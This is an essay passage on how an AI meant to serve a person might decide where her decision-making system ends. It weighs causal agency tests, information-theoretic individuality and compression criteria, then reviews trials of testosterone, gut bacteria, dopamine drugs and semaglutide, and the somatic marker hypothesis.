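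The test's result also depends on whether the system is taken to include the process that made it. If someone swapped the heater that a thermostat controls for a cooler, the thermostat would behave as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. Similarly, they generally don't count a policy that has stopped learning as an agent, but they do count the training process that produced it. By this reasoning, the default scheme in Ana's pension would be an agent only together with the people who set it, and only if they would have chosen another default had its effects on savers been different.

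All of this depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues say. If a model omits the thing an agent ultimately wants but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as the goals. For example, a model of Ana that included snacks but not her energy level would imply that she wants snacks for their own sake. If a model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables, such as that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each one, but somebody has to choose the variables before their algorithms can start.

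The level of detail can even change the number of agents. In one of their examples, a common reinforcement learning design, a "critic" predicts the reward for each available action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose one. The detailed model has two agents with different goals. The actor's goal is to choose the action that the critic predicts will bring the most reward, and the critic's is to make its predictions match the actual reward. A coarser model has one agent, whose goal is to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both as accurate descriptions of the same system. If something similar is true of a brain, the question of whether Ana has one set of goals or several may have no answer until someone chooses the level of detail.

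Shared goals cause the opposite problem. When Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a person and a robot that both act to satisfy the person's preferences, it assigns every decision to a single agent. They call this result incorrect, trace it to a broken assumption, and hope to fix it in later work. Until then, the procedure would count Ana and her husband as one agent in any matter where they wanted exactly the same thing, such as a comfortable retirement, even though agreement is weak evidence that two people are one decision-maker.

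A modeller can also credit someone with a choice that nobody made. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint about a very small simulated world, measures a system's control by how much information its actions carry about later events outside it. A fixed external schedule scores one bit if the modeller treats it as the system's action, and zero if it is treated as part of the circumstances. Ana's pension contributions, for example, might rise every April on the scheme's timetable. An AI that recorded each rise as her action would wrongly conclude that she chose to save more each year.

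Measuring how much of an action comes from within doesn't find the boundary either. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) reports such a measurement for simulated creatures that evolved to catch some falling blocks and dodge others. Each had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes between them. Among the successful creatures, hidden nodes accounted for more of the immediate causation of movement in those with one sensor than in those that did the same task with two. This makes sense because a creature that sees less has to rely more on memory. But the experimenters had decided beforehand which nodes were inside. If they had treated one of the hidden nodes as an external notebook, less of the same movement would have counted as coming from within.

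### Information carried into the future

Biologists face a version of Ana's problem with ant colonies, viruses and microbial mats, where it isn't obvious what the individual is. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, propose to find individuals by how well a system's present predicts its future. They use mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Sₙ be the state of a candidate system at one moment and Eₙ the state of its environment. Two of their quantities are

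autonomy = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

non-closure = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

Autonomy measures how well the system's current state predicts its next one. Non-closure measures how much information about the environment improves that prediction. To find the boundary, one counts variables from the environment as part of the system and recalculates both measures. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, there is reason to think the added variables were part of the individual all along.

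Autonomy would be a poor guide by itself. Krakauer and colleagues show that it can never fall as the system grows, so the largest system always scores at least as high as any other. Suppose Ana's present state gives 5 bits of information about her next state, and her house contains a clock that nobody reads. The clock has eight positions and moves forward by one at each step. Its present position determines its next one, which adds 3 bits, so Ana and the clock together have an autonomy of 8 bits.

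Non-closure is more discriminating. Enlarging the system removes the influence that the new part used to have on Ana from outside, but adds whatever influence the remaining environment has on the new part. In these invented figures, Ana alone has a non-closure of 1 bit:

| Added to Ana | Influence on Ana, now internal | New influence from outside | Non-closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
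| Unread clock | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Notebook | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weather | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Traffic light on a timer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The clock stays out because including it makes no difference to non-closure. The weather also stays out, because including Ana's local weather exposes the system to every approaching pressure front. The notebook goes in because only Ana writes in it. So far these verdicts are reasonable, and they show that the measure can do more than detect influence. But the traffic light on her way to work also goes in, because it affects when she crosses the road and nothing outside affects its timer. The notebook and the traffic light both influence Ana and are well insulated from everything else, but something can meet both conditions without being part of her.

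Mutual information depends on variation, so a variable that has the same value throughout the record shares no information with any other variable. If Ana's pledge stayed the same for as long as anyone observed her, it would contribute nothing to either measure, wherever one looked for it. But a value extraction method should probably give a lot of weight to a commitment she never wavered from.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't said how to identify the best variables, and that the choice of time scale is critical because the regularities may not appear over very short or very long periods. They hope that running the procedure will itself support some choices over others. In the published version of the theory, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) add that individuality comes in degrees and that individuals can contain other individuals. This suits cells, organisms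 and colonies, but it also means the theory was never meant to give a single answer for each piece of matter. A method for serving Ana needs a single answer.

A recent application shows that the best-scoring unit can change with conditions. In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) simulated species that evolve together and scored groups of them by how well each group's past predicted its future. They adjusted the scores for group size so that larger groups didn't automatically score higher. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species outscored single species. Near the mutation rate at which stable populations broke down, single species scored highest. The rule and the basic mechanisms of reproduction and mutation stayed the same throughout, but the best-scoring individual changed with the mutation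 rate. By analogy, a rule of this kind might count Ana and her husband as one system in a settled year and as two during a crisis.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, adds interventions to the theory. Two exact copies of an object contain the same information, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart, but changing one affects its own future and need not affect the other's. If Ana keeps a photocopy of her notebook in a drawer, altering the notebook changes where her money goes, but altering the photocopy doesn't. Doubrovinski also replaces mutual information, for some purposes, with algorithmic information, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a particular string. One can then ask how much of one actual object persists, without averaging over objects that might have been there instead, so an unchanging pledge need not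 go undetected.

Roughly, an earlier region counts as the ancestor of a later one if a program of at most k bits can locate the later region, and if, for at least three quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region, another k bits are enough to recover the change from its effects. These conditions rule out descendants assembled from scattered cells that happen to carry the right information. The individuals one finds depend on the threshold k, and Doubrovinski treats a split between individuals as more robust if it persists over a wider range of thresholds. For one simple rule on a square grid, there is a proof that a square pattern with sides of length q splits into four separate individuals by step q, and that the split persists over a range of thresholds of order q². The theory so far covers only cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed local rules, and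 nobody has applied it to anything like a person.

### The shortest description

Ku's criteria for choosing among decision algorithms include compression, so one might try to choose the boundary by compression too. The best boundary would then be the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of Ana's conduct takes 600 bits to describe with a model of her brain alone. Including another object in the model adds some bits, but saves others if the object helps to predict what she does.

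| Model | Cost of addition | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Brain and notebook | 50 | 130 | 520 |
| Brain and weather | 40 | 90 | 550 |
| Brain and unread clock | 20 | 0 | 620 |

Adding the clock lengthens the description, so the rule excludes it. Adding the notebook shortens the description, which fits the view that the notebook is part of Ana's mind. Adding the weather also shortens it. If the two savings don't overlap, a model with both the notebook and the weather takes only 470 bits, so the rule includes both.

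Knowing about an object gives the same saving whichever side of the boundary the object is on. "Ana takes the bus when it rains" is equally informative whether rain is an input to her or a part of her. We can use predictive gain to choose what to mention when explaining her behavior, but not to separate the parts of the system from its inputs.

One could respond by making the model predict everything inside the boundary, not just Ana's conduct. If a year of weather takes 300 bits to describe, including it brings the total to 850. If the notebook's contents take another 10, because it changes only when she writes in it, the total with the notebook is 530, still below 600. The rule then gives the expected verdicts, for much the same reason as in the non-closure table, but it also fails in the same places. A traffic light on a timer takes almost no bits to predict, so the rule could include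 it. The least predictable parts of Ana's brain take many bits, so the rule would shorten the description by leaving them out.

Orseau and colleagues proposed a compression test, under which a system is an agent if one can compress its behaviour by assuming that it pursues an objective. Kenton and colleagues raise two separate objections to it. First, when only a few behaviours are possible, there is little to compress. Recording whether Ana joins the pension scheme or opts out takes a single bit, and no theory of her goals can shorten that. Second, the test depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

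Ku's scoring criteria also include coherence, instrumental rationality and ambition. Rationality gives some reason to leave the weather out of Ana's system. Suppose we include the rain and translate it as the belief that it is raining. On mornings when she fails to notice the rain and leaves without her umbrella, the enlarged system believes that it is raining, wants to stay dry and walks out unprotected. It scores worse than Ana does with the rain left out, because then she is merely ignorant. But if she always noticed the rain, there would be no penalty for including it. And if she sometimes gave from memory and sent money to a charity that she had crossed out, including the notebook would incur the same penalty as the rain. The rationality score here depends on how reliably information reaches her decisions. Some philosophers think that reliable access matters to what belongs to a mind,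 but a scoring rule can't establish that claim, so it has to be defended separately.

A rule that draws the boundary to maximise rationality is also biased in a way that can misrepresent what Ana wants. On her own, she might keep all her savings in a current account and be vaguely unhappy about it. Together, she and her husband invest sensibly for a retirement they appear to care about. Because the couple score higher on rationality than Ana does, the rule would draw the boundary around both of them and attribute the couple's goals to her. It could also exclude whatever part of Ana makes her inconsistent, such as her hunger or her temper, even though she might regard it as her own.

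Coherence can be raised in the same way, since excluding one side of a conflict often removes it. Ambition favours a wider boundary, because a bigger system offers more to explain. Ku intended the criteria for comparing algorithms within one system, so scores from before and after a boundary change describe different systems. Someone could invent a rule for comparing those scores, but it would amount to a new principle for choosing boundaries.

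### Is every boundary as good as any other?

The repeated need for an extra choice might reflect something about agency itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. The paper starts from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. It then argues that each of these conditions depends on a prior commitment.

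In Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing. Jiang showed that the optimal policy can change with the boundary. A wall hardly acts when a wrecking ball knocks it down, while a bird does act when it flaps its wings. The formal way to draw this contrast is a causal test like Kenton and colleagues', but its answer depends on the choice of variables. We can also attribute some goal to anything with outputs. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees might have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that links each situation to an action responds to new situations, but the rule itself never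 changes.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame made up of these four commitments, and they call the choices involved arbitrary. If that means every choice is as good as every other, then no boundary for Ana is better than any other, and an AI would be just as justified in serving a system made up of her left hemisphere and the boiler.

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a frame, but their argument doesn't show that all frames are equally good. Two acceptable frames that disagree are enough to establish the first claim. The second would require ruling out every reason for preferring one frame, which they don't try to do. They claim that nearly all agents have many *plausible* boundaries, and that some cases have at least two *plausible* choices of causal variables. These claims already assume that some choices are implausible. They also ask how to choose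 an appropriate frame and say it is unclear "which frame-selection principles are defensible", so some may be. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames, and a formal proof, to later work.

The boundary around Ana may depend on a choice that the physical facts leave open, as speed depends on the choice of reference frame. A passenger on a train is still relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. Both descriptions are correct, but someone standing on the track has a strong reason to use the second, because they need to know how fast the train is approaching. That reason comes from their purpose, not from physics. Similarly, the purpose of reading Ana's values makes some boundaries much better than others.

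The argument shows that a method like Ku's needs a principle for choosing frames. Abel and colleagues mention one possible principle, which is to prefer the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. This may work well for a scientist who wants to forecast what Ana does. For an AI meant to serve her, it has the same problem as the compression example, where the weather was included because it improved the forecast.

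Frame-dependence might matter less in practice than in theory, since some conclusions may hold in every reasonable frame, as the average reward of a policy does in Jiang's analysis. If models of Ana's brain, her whole body, and her body and notebook all show that she wants her donations to reach the charities she chose, an AI can act on that without choosing among the models. It would have to settle the boundary only where the models give different answers, as they do on whether to feed her on the drug. But someone still has to decide which systems to consider, because almost no conclusion would hold for every possible system.

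Another option is to let Ana choose the boundary. She may have views about whether her hunger or her husband counts as part of her decision-making, and Ku's method already gives weight to a person's higher-order preferences. But the AI has to read those preferences from some system before it can use them to define the system. It could start with her brain, find out where she thinks she ends, redraw the boundary there and repeat the process. If starting from her brain and starting from her whole household led to the same boundary, the AI could use either. None of these rules guarantees that, and starting from the household might well lead to a wider boundary than starting from Ana alone.

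## Do hormones, gut bacteria and drugs change what people choose?

Ana's drug and its effect on her setpoint are fictional. If real changes in the body had little effect on what people choose, an AI could leave them out of its model, and nobody would need to decide whether they are part of the decision-making system. Experimenters can test for an effect by giving some people a hormone, a bacterial supplement or a drug and others a placebo, then comparing the two groups' choices.

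A difference between the groups shows that the treatment influenced the choices, but not how. Suppose Ana starts taking a real appetite drug and leaves a slice of cake on her plate. The drug might have changed her values, so that she no longer cares for cake. It might have improved her self-control, so that she likes cake as much as ever but finds it easier to stick to her plan of eating less. Or it might have given her false information, by making her feel full on an empty stomach, so that she wrongly thinks she has eaten enough. Tests can sometimes tell these apart. If false information put Ana off the cake, telling her that her stomach is empty might bring her back to it. If the drug improves her self-control, it should affect her choice less when she orders dessert a day ahead, with no cake in front of her. Most trials include no such test, so their results usually fit more than one explanation.

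### Testosterone

Experiments on hormones and economic choice often use simple games played for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum such as $10. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. One experiment reported that testosterone made men's offers less generous, and another that it made women's offers more generous. Other small studies linked testosterone to lower trust and riskier investments.

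In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier experiments that found any significant effect had between 24 and 118 participants. Samples that small often produce false positives, particularly if researchers measure many outcomes and decide afterwards which to emphasise.

Their own trial had 1,000 men. Half of them applied a gel containing 11 mg of testosterone inside their noses and half applied a placebo gel, without knowing which they had. In earlier work, this dose raised testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%. Half an hour later, when the level should have been near its peak, the men began a series of tasks that included the ultimatum game. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenters triple it, and the trustee decides how much to return.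 In the dictator game, one player simply decides how much to give away. The researchers registered nine hypotheses and a plan for testing them after they had started collecting data but before they looked at any. The trial supported none of the nine. These are the results for six of them:

| Choice | Difference on testosterone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of $10 | +5.5 cents | −8.5 to +19.4 |
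| Unfair offers rejected | +1.5 percentage points | −2.6 to +5.6 |
| Investment in the trust game, out of $10 | +7.8 cents | −23.5 to +39.2 |
| Share of the tripled investment returned | +0.4 percentage points | −1.5 to +2.2 |
| Gift in the dictator game, out of $10 | −3.7 cents | −29.6 to +22.3 |
| Chose to be paid by competition | +1.9 percentage points | −4.1 to +7.9 |

The other three hypotheses concerned attitudes to risk, attitudes to losses, and whether the men gave less to charity when giving cost them more.

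The trial was large enough for Dreber and colleagues to find strong evidence against all but small effects in the predicted directions. In terms of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, the evidence was against effects larger than about 0.15 for trust-game investments and loss aversion, and larger than 0.26 for risk aversion. The limits for their other main outcomes were in between. With an effect of 0.26, a randomly chosen man on testosterone would be bolder than a randomly chosen man from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

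The trial tested one dose in men over a couple of hours, so it can't show what testosterone does to women, what years of high or low levels do, or how the hormone shapes the brain before birth and in puberty. Dreber and colleagues mention a four-week trial in 200 menopausal women that also found no effect on economic choices, but that trial had less power to detect one. An average effect of zero could also hide opposite effects in different people. The researchers checked whether the effect depended on a man's natural hormone levels and found no strong evidence that it did.

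*Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier positive result on something the large trial didn't measure. The researchers gave 243 men a testosterone gel or a placebo and asked them to choose between clothing brands of similar quality but different prestige. The men on testosterone had a stronger preference for the prestigious brands (d = 0.18), and in a second task they were more favourable to products advertised as raising their owner's status (d = 0.28). Nobody bought anything, and the p-values of 0.04 and 0.02 are only "suggestive" by the stricter standard that Dreber and colleagues adopted. Testosterone didn't change how prestigious the men thought the brands were, so if the effect is real, it looks more like a change in what they wanted than in what they believed.

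Drawing the boundary around a man's body instead of his brain makes testosterone part of his state rather than a parameter. For the choices in the large trial, this makes no practical difference, because an AI using either boundary would, on average, attribute much the same generosity and appetite for risk to the men before and after the dose.

### Gut bacteria

Gut bacteria affect the supply of chemicals the body uses to make dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers. In *Impact of the gut microbiome composition on social decision-making*, Falkenstein, Simon and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing the bacteria would change how people respond to unfairness. For seven weeks, 51 men took a daily supplement of live bacteria and inulin, a fibre that feeds them, while 50 men took a placebo. Before and after the seven weeks, each man played the ultimatum game, accepting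 or rejecting 20 offers of €0 to €5 out of €10.

The supplement group rejected more offers after the seven weeks than before (p = 0.031), while the placebo group showed no significant change (p = 0.406). The increase came from offers of 30 to 40% of the money. The men didn't become more likely to reject lower offers, which people usually reject anyway.

However, the men assigned to the supplement were already rejecting fewer offers than the others before they took it, even though assignment was random. A group that starts unusually low by chance tends to drift back towards the average, which would look just like an effect of the supplement. Falkenstein and colleagues responded by comparing how much each group changed, and the difference on the 30 to 40% offers was still significant (p = 0.032). But this comparison doesn't remove the drift, because the drift is also a change from the starting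 point.

The evidence for a mechanism is weaker still. The supplement altered the bacteria more in men whose two main groups of gut bacteria were out of balance at the start. Among men with this imbalance whose blood levels of tyrosine, a raw material for dopamine, fell, those on the supplement became more likely to reject unfair offers than those on the placebo (p = 0.049). The researchers hadn't planned to divide the men by their bacterial balance, and the tyrosine comparison involved only a small subgroup.

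A replication would have to test the supplement again, preferably with more people and with groups that start out alike. Falkenstein and colleagues cite related experiments, but these changed other things. In one, a drink that lowered tryptophan, a raw material for serotonin, made people reject more unfair offers. In another, a breakfast that lowered tyrosine did the same. These results make it more plausible that diet can affect reactions to unfairness, but the experiments didn't test whether bacteria do.

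If the supplement does work, it might have changed how much the men cared about fairness. In a common economic model, a responder puts a weight α on getting less than the proposer, so an offer of x euros out of 10 is worth

x − α(10 − 2x)

and he rejects it if the result is negative. He therefore rejects €2 if α is above 1/3, €3 if it is above 3/4, and €4 if it is above 2. Suppose the supplement raised a man's α from 0.6 to 0.9. He would start to reject €3, while still rejecting €2 and accepting €4. This is similar to the pattern in the trial, where only the middling offers were affected. But he would also start to reject €3 if he cared about fairness as much as before and had become worse at controlling his anger, or if he now took the same offer as a sign of contempt. The trial can't separate these explanations.

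The men could not sense which bacteria they carried, so the bacteria would be a parameter of the brain and not an input to it. If the system included the whole gut, the bacteria would be part of its state, but it would then contain several species besides humans.

### Dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, which is involved in movement and learning from rewards. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine's receptors directly. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also lists rarer cases, such as a man who got seven tattoos in six months and planned five more.

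Estimates of how common this is vary a lot. The largest survey, of over 3,000 patients, found compulsive behaviour in 14% of them, according to the German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* (Tolosa, Ebersbach and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 861 patients online. About 45% reported at least one such behaviour, including binge eating (23.2%), compulsive shopping (15.1%) and pathological gambling (4.2%). Those patients volunteered through patient groups and judged their own behaviour, so the figures may not hold for patients in general.

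Comparisons with healthy people are more informative. *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Molde, Moussavi and colleagues, 2018) combined 14 studies covering 2,371 patients and 2,168 healthy people. The patients had 2.7 times the healthy group's odds of compulsive gambling and 2.3 times the odds of compulsive eating. Their odds of compulsive buying were 1.8 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.99 to 3.27, so this difference could be due to chance.

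The disease itself doesn't seem to be responsible. In three of the 14 studies, the patients had not yet begun treatment. Compulsive behaviour affected 16.5% of patients and 20% of healthy people in one of these studies, 18.5% and 20.3% in another, and 21% and 18% in the third. Using a statistical model of all the studies, Molde and colleagues estimated that untreated patients had about the same odds of compulsive behaviour as healthy people (an odds ratio of 1.03) and that treatment multiplied those odds by 2.46.

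Untreated patients have usually been ill for less time, however, so it also helps to compare patients who take different drugs. A Luxembourg study, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020), found a disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients on dopamine agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk rose with the dose. None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to compulsive behaviour anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that age and agonists each affect the risk after allowing for the other.

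Some of the best evidence that the drug causes the behaviour comes from patients who stop taking it. One man developed an urge to smoke while on the agonist pramipexole. The urge disappeared when he stopped taking it and came back when he switched to another agonist, ropinirole. A conference summary by Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, describes a study in which 17.1% of patients on agonists developed an impulse control disorder, which in many cases receded after they reduced or stopped the drug. It is less clear how often the behaviour goes away. *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, by Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), found only four earlier reports on this. A Brazilian guideline, *Guidelines for Parkinson's disease management part II*, reports that there are no high-quality controlled studies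 of treatment and passes on expert advice to reduce the agonist gradually. According to *Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, some patients resist giving up the agonist and some have withdrawal symptoms.

So the drugs very probably change what some people choose. What kind of change this is depends on how the drugs work. Dopamine normally signals the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward they got. Its level rises after a pleasant surprise and dips after a disappointment. Zhang and colleagues describe a theory that agonists disturb this signal by stimulating the receptors too much. The theory fits evidence that patients with these disorders learn less from bad outcomes than other people do.

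An invented example shows how much difference this can make. A man repeatedly places a bet that wins €10 with probability 0.4 and loses €10 with probability 0.6, so he loses €2 on average. After each bet he updates V, his estimate of what the bet is worth, by a fraction a of the surprise:

new V = V + a × (result − V)

If a is the same after wins and losses, V will hover around the correct value of −2. Suppose the drug makes him learn only a quarter as much from losses. V then settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

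0.4 × 4 × (10 − V) = 0.6 × 1 × (V + 10)

This gives V ≈ 4.5, so he expects to gain €4.50 from a bet that costs him €2. He wants money as much as before and is pursuing it sensibly, given what he believes. An AI that gave him more money to gamble with would therefore be acting on his mistaken belief.

Zhang and colleagues also report that agonists make patients discount delayed rewards more heavily. A patient who now cares less about next year might have different values than before, though most people would call this impulsiveness. Some evidence suggests that the drugs also weaken the brain's ability to inhibit actions. The German guideline defines these disorders as a "failure to resist an impulse", which assumes that the patient is trying to resist, or at least has reason to. Yet Molde and colleagues note that patients often feel no distress about what they do. An AI could test for false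 beliefs by showing the gambler a record of his losses. If he accepted it and kept gambling, false beliefs alone would not explain his behavior.

The agonist is also a parameter of the brain. We can't tell from prescribing data whether the desires it produces are the patient's own.

### Appetite drugs

A real drug like Ana's is semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, which imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. In a 2017 trial, John Blundell and colleagues gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. When they could eat as much as they liked for a day, they ate 24% less on semaglutide than on the placebo. They also reported less hunger, fewer food cravings and a weaker preference for fatty foods.

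Trials in 2025 and 2026 tested whether the same drug reduces drinking. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults who were not trying to drink less. Those on semaglutide had weaker cravings from week to week and drank less on the days when they drank. But they didn't drink on fewer days, and the average amount they drank across all days wasn't significantly lower.

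In a laboratory session near the end of the treatment, participants had their favourite drink in front of them and could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes to start. They then had two hours to drink as much as they wanted. The people on semaglutide drank less, but only 25 of the 48 participants provided complete data for this comparison. The drug did not change how long people waited or whether they drank at all. If it had improved their self-control, they might have waited longer for the money. The results fit better with the drug making each further drink less appealing, but the trial was small, so this is only weak evidence.

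In a larger trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 108 people with both alcohol use disorder and obesity received semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks. All of them also received cognitive behavioural therapy. HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) reports that heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and by 26.4 on the placebo. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, give the difference as 13.7 points instead of 14.7, perhaps because of a statistical adjustment. With either figure, the improvement in the placebo group was more than half as large as in the semaglutide group.

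A third trial gave semaglutide tablets or a placebo to 50 adults for eight weeks. Those on semaglutide had fewer heavy drinking days and less craving in daily life, according to CU Anschutz's announcement, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026). But Singh and Das point out that the drug made no significant difference to the trial's main measure, which was craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory. An earlier trial of a related drug, exenatide, also found no significant effect on its main measure of drinking, although the drug reduced the brain's response to pictures and other reminders of alcohol. Only 58 of that trial's 127 patients finished, according to the review *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*.

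Together, these trials make it likely that semaglutide reduces heavy drinking, but they don't establish that it reduces the desire for alcohol itself. Singh and Das mention other possible explanations: the drug slows the emptying of the stomach, makes people feel full sooner and often causes nausea. Someone who drinks less because they have learned that a third beer makes them feel sick while on the drug may still want to drink as they used to. Among the 13 smokers in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, cigarettes per day fell more on semaglutide than on the placebo. This suggests that fullness doesn't explain the whole effect, since smoking doesn't make people full. But nausea could put people off smoking too, and 13 people is a very small sample.

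The gut hormone GLP-1 and the drug semaglutide act on the same receptors but can play different roles. GLP-1 from the gut rises after a meal, so the brain can use it as an input that means roughly "food has arrived". A weekly injection of semaglutide keeps the signal strong whether or not the person has eaten, so it no longer carries information about their last meal. The drug then acts either as a false input to the brain or as a parameter that lowers appetite. If the system's boundary includes the body, the hormone and the drug in the blood are both part of its state.

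None of this shows whether a drug like Ana's lowers her target or only makes her feel closer to it. Knowing what happens after people stop taking the drug would help, but Singh and Das say that, for alcohol, no trial has shown whether the benefits last.

### Damasio's somatic markers

Hormones and drugs might nudge decisions without being needed for them. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio made the stronger claim that good decisions normally depend on feelings from the body. He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They kept their intelligence and memory but made ruinous choices about money, work and relationships.

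Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a tight stomach, and the brain links that reaction to the option. When the person later considers the same option, the brain brings the reaction back, and the bad feeling steers them away before they have worked through the pros and cons. The reaction can occur in the body, or the brain can simulate it, which Damasio called the "as-if body loop". On his account, the patients could reason about their options but no longer had the feelings that mark some of them as bad.

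Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues developed the Iowa gambling task to test this. A player draws cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, but occasional penalties add up to $1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Each card from C and D wins $50, and the penalties add up to $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy people first sampled all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept drawing from A and B.

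In 1997, Bechara and colleagues measured how much the players' skin sweated during the task. The ten healthy players began to sweat before reaching for the bad decks, even before they could say what was wrong with those decks. The six patients never showed this response. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, which suggests that knowing a choice is bad is not always enough to stop someone from making it.

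Critics have offered other explanations for each part of this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that by the time people chose well, they could usually say which decks were better, so the sweating may accompany knowledge they already have. Sweating may also depend on how much is at stake rather than on whether a deck is bad. When Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing the good decks. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they reordered the cards to remove this run, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may have struggled with the original order because they had trouble giving up that preference,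 rather than because they lacked gut feelings.

The most direct evidence comes from people whose brains get less feedback from their bodies. Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) tested people with spinal cord injuries high in the neck, which cut off most sensation from below. Helen Heims and colleagues (2004) tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. Neither group did worse on the gambling task than healthy people. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that other signals still reach the brain. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones travel in the blood. They can also appeal to the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates the bodily reaction.

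Bodily feelings seem to influence some people's choices. In an experiment with a similar card game, Barnaby Dunn and colleagues (2010) found that people who were good at sensing their own heartbeat followed their bodily reactions more closely. This helped them when their reactions favoured the good decks and hurt them when their reactions favoured the bad ones.

If somatic markers exist, they are inputs to a decision. A tight stomach over deck A signals that the deck is dangerous, and that signal can be right or wrong. A person who lost such signals would have less information about how to make money but would want it just as much. An AI that knew the odds could make up for the loss by telling the person which decks to avoid, but the patients who already knew which decks were bad and chose badly anyway would need a different kind of help.

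### How far this supports a wider boundary

Dopamine agonists produce the largest and best-supported change in behaviour, but they give little reason to extend the boundary of the decision-making system beyond the brain. The drug reaches the patient through his stomach and blood and acts on receptors in his brain. A model of his brain that includes the drug as a parameter can describe every change in his gambling. The evidence does count against a brain model with fixed settings, because the same brain on and off an agonist may seem to belong to two people with different tastes.

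Appetite is a better case for including the body, because the influence runs both ways. Eating changes the hormones that the gut releases, and those hormones change how much a person eats next. An AI would have to model Ana's gut as well as her brain to predict when she will be hungry tomorrow. But two-way influence alone doesn't make the gut part of Ana, since a thermostat and the air in a room also influence each other, and few people would call the air part of the thermostat. Counting her gut as part of her requires another reason, such as the idea that keeping her body in good condition is one of her goals and not just a means to other goals.

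Evidence from people with reduced bodily feedback counts against including the body's responses in the decision-making system, at least for decisions like those in the gambling task. If somebody can choose normally without feeling most of their body, its responses aren't a necessary part of that system. The as-if loop doesn't support a wider boundary either, because if the brain can simulate the reactions it needs, a system that contains only the brain already contains the markers. These patients' bodies still supplied their brains with nutrients and hormones, so the results don't show how a brain would decide without a body.

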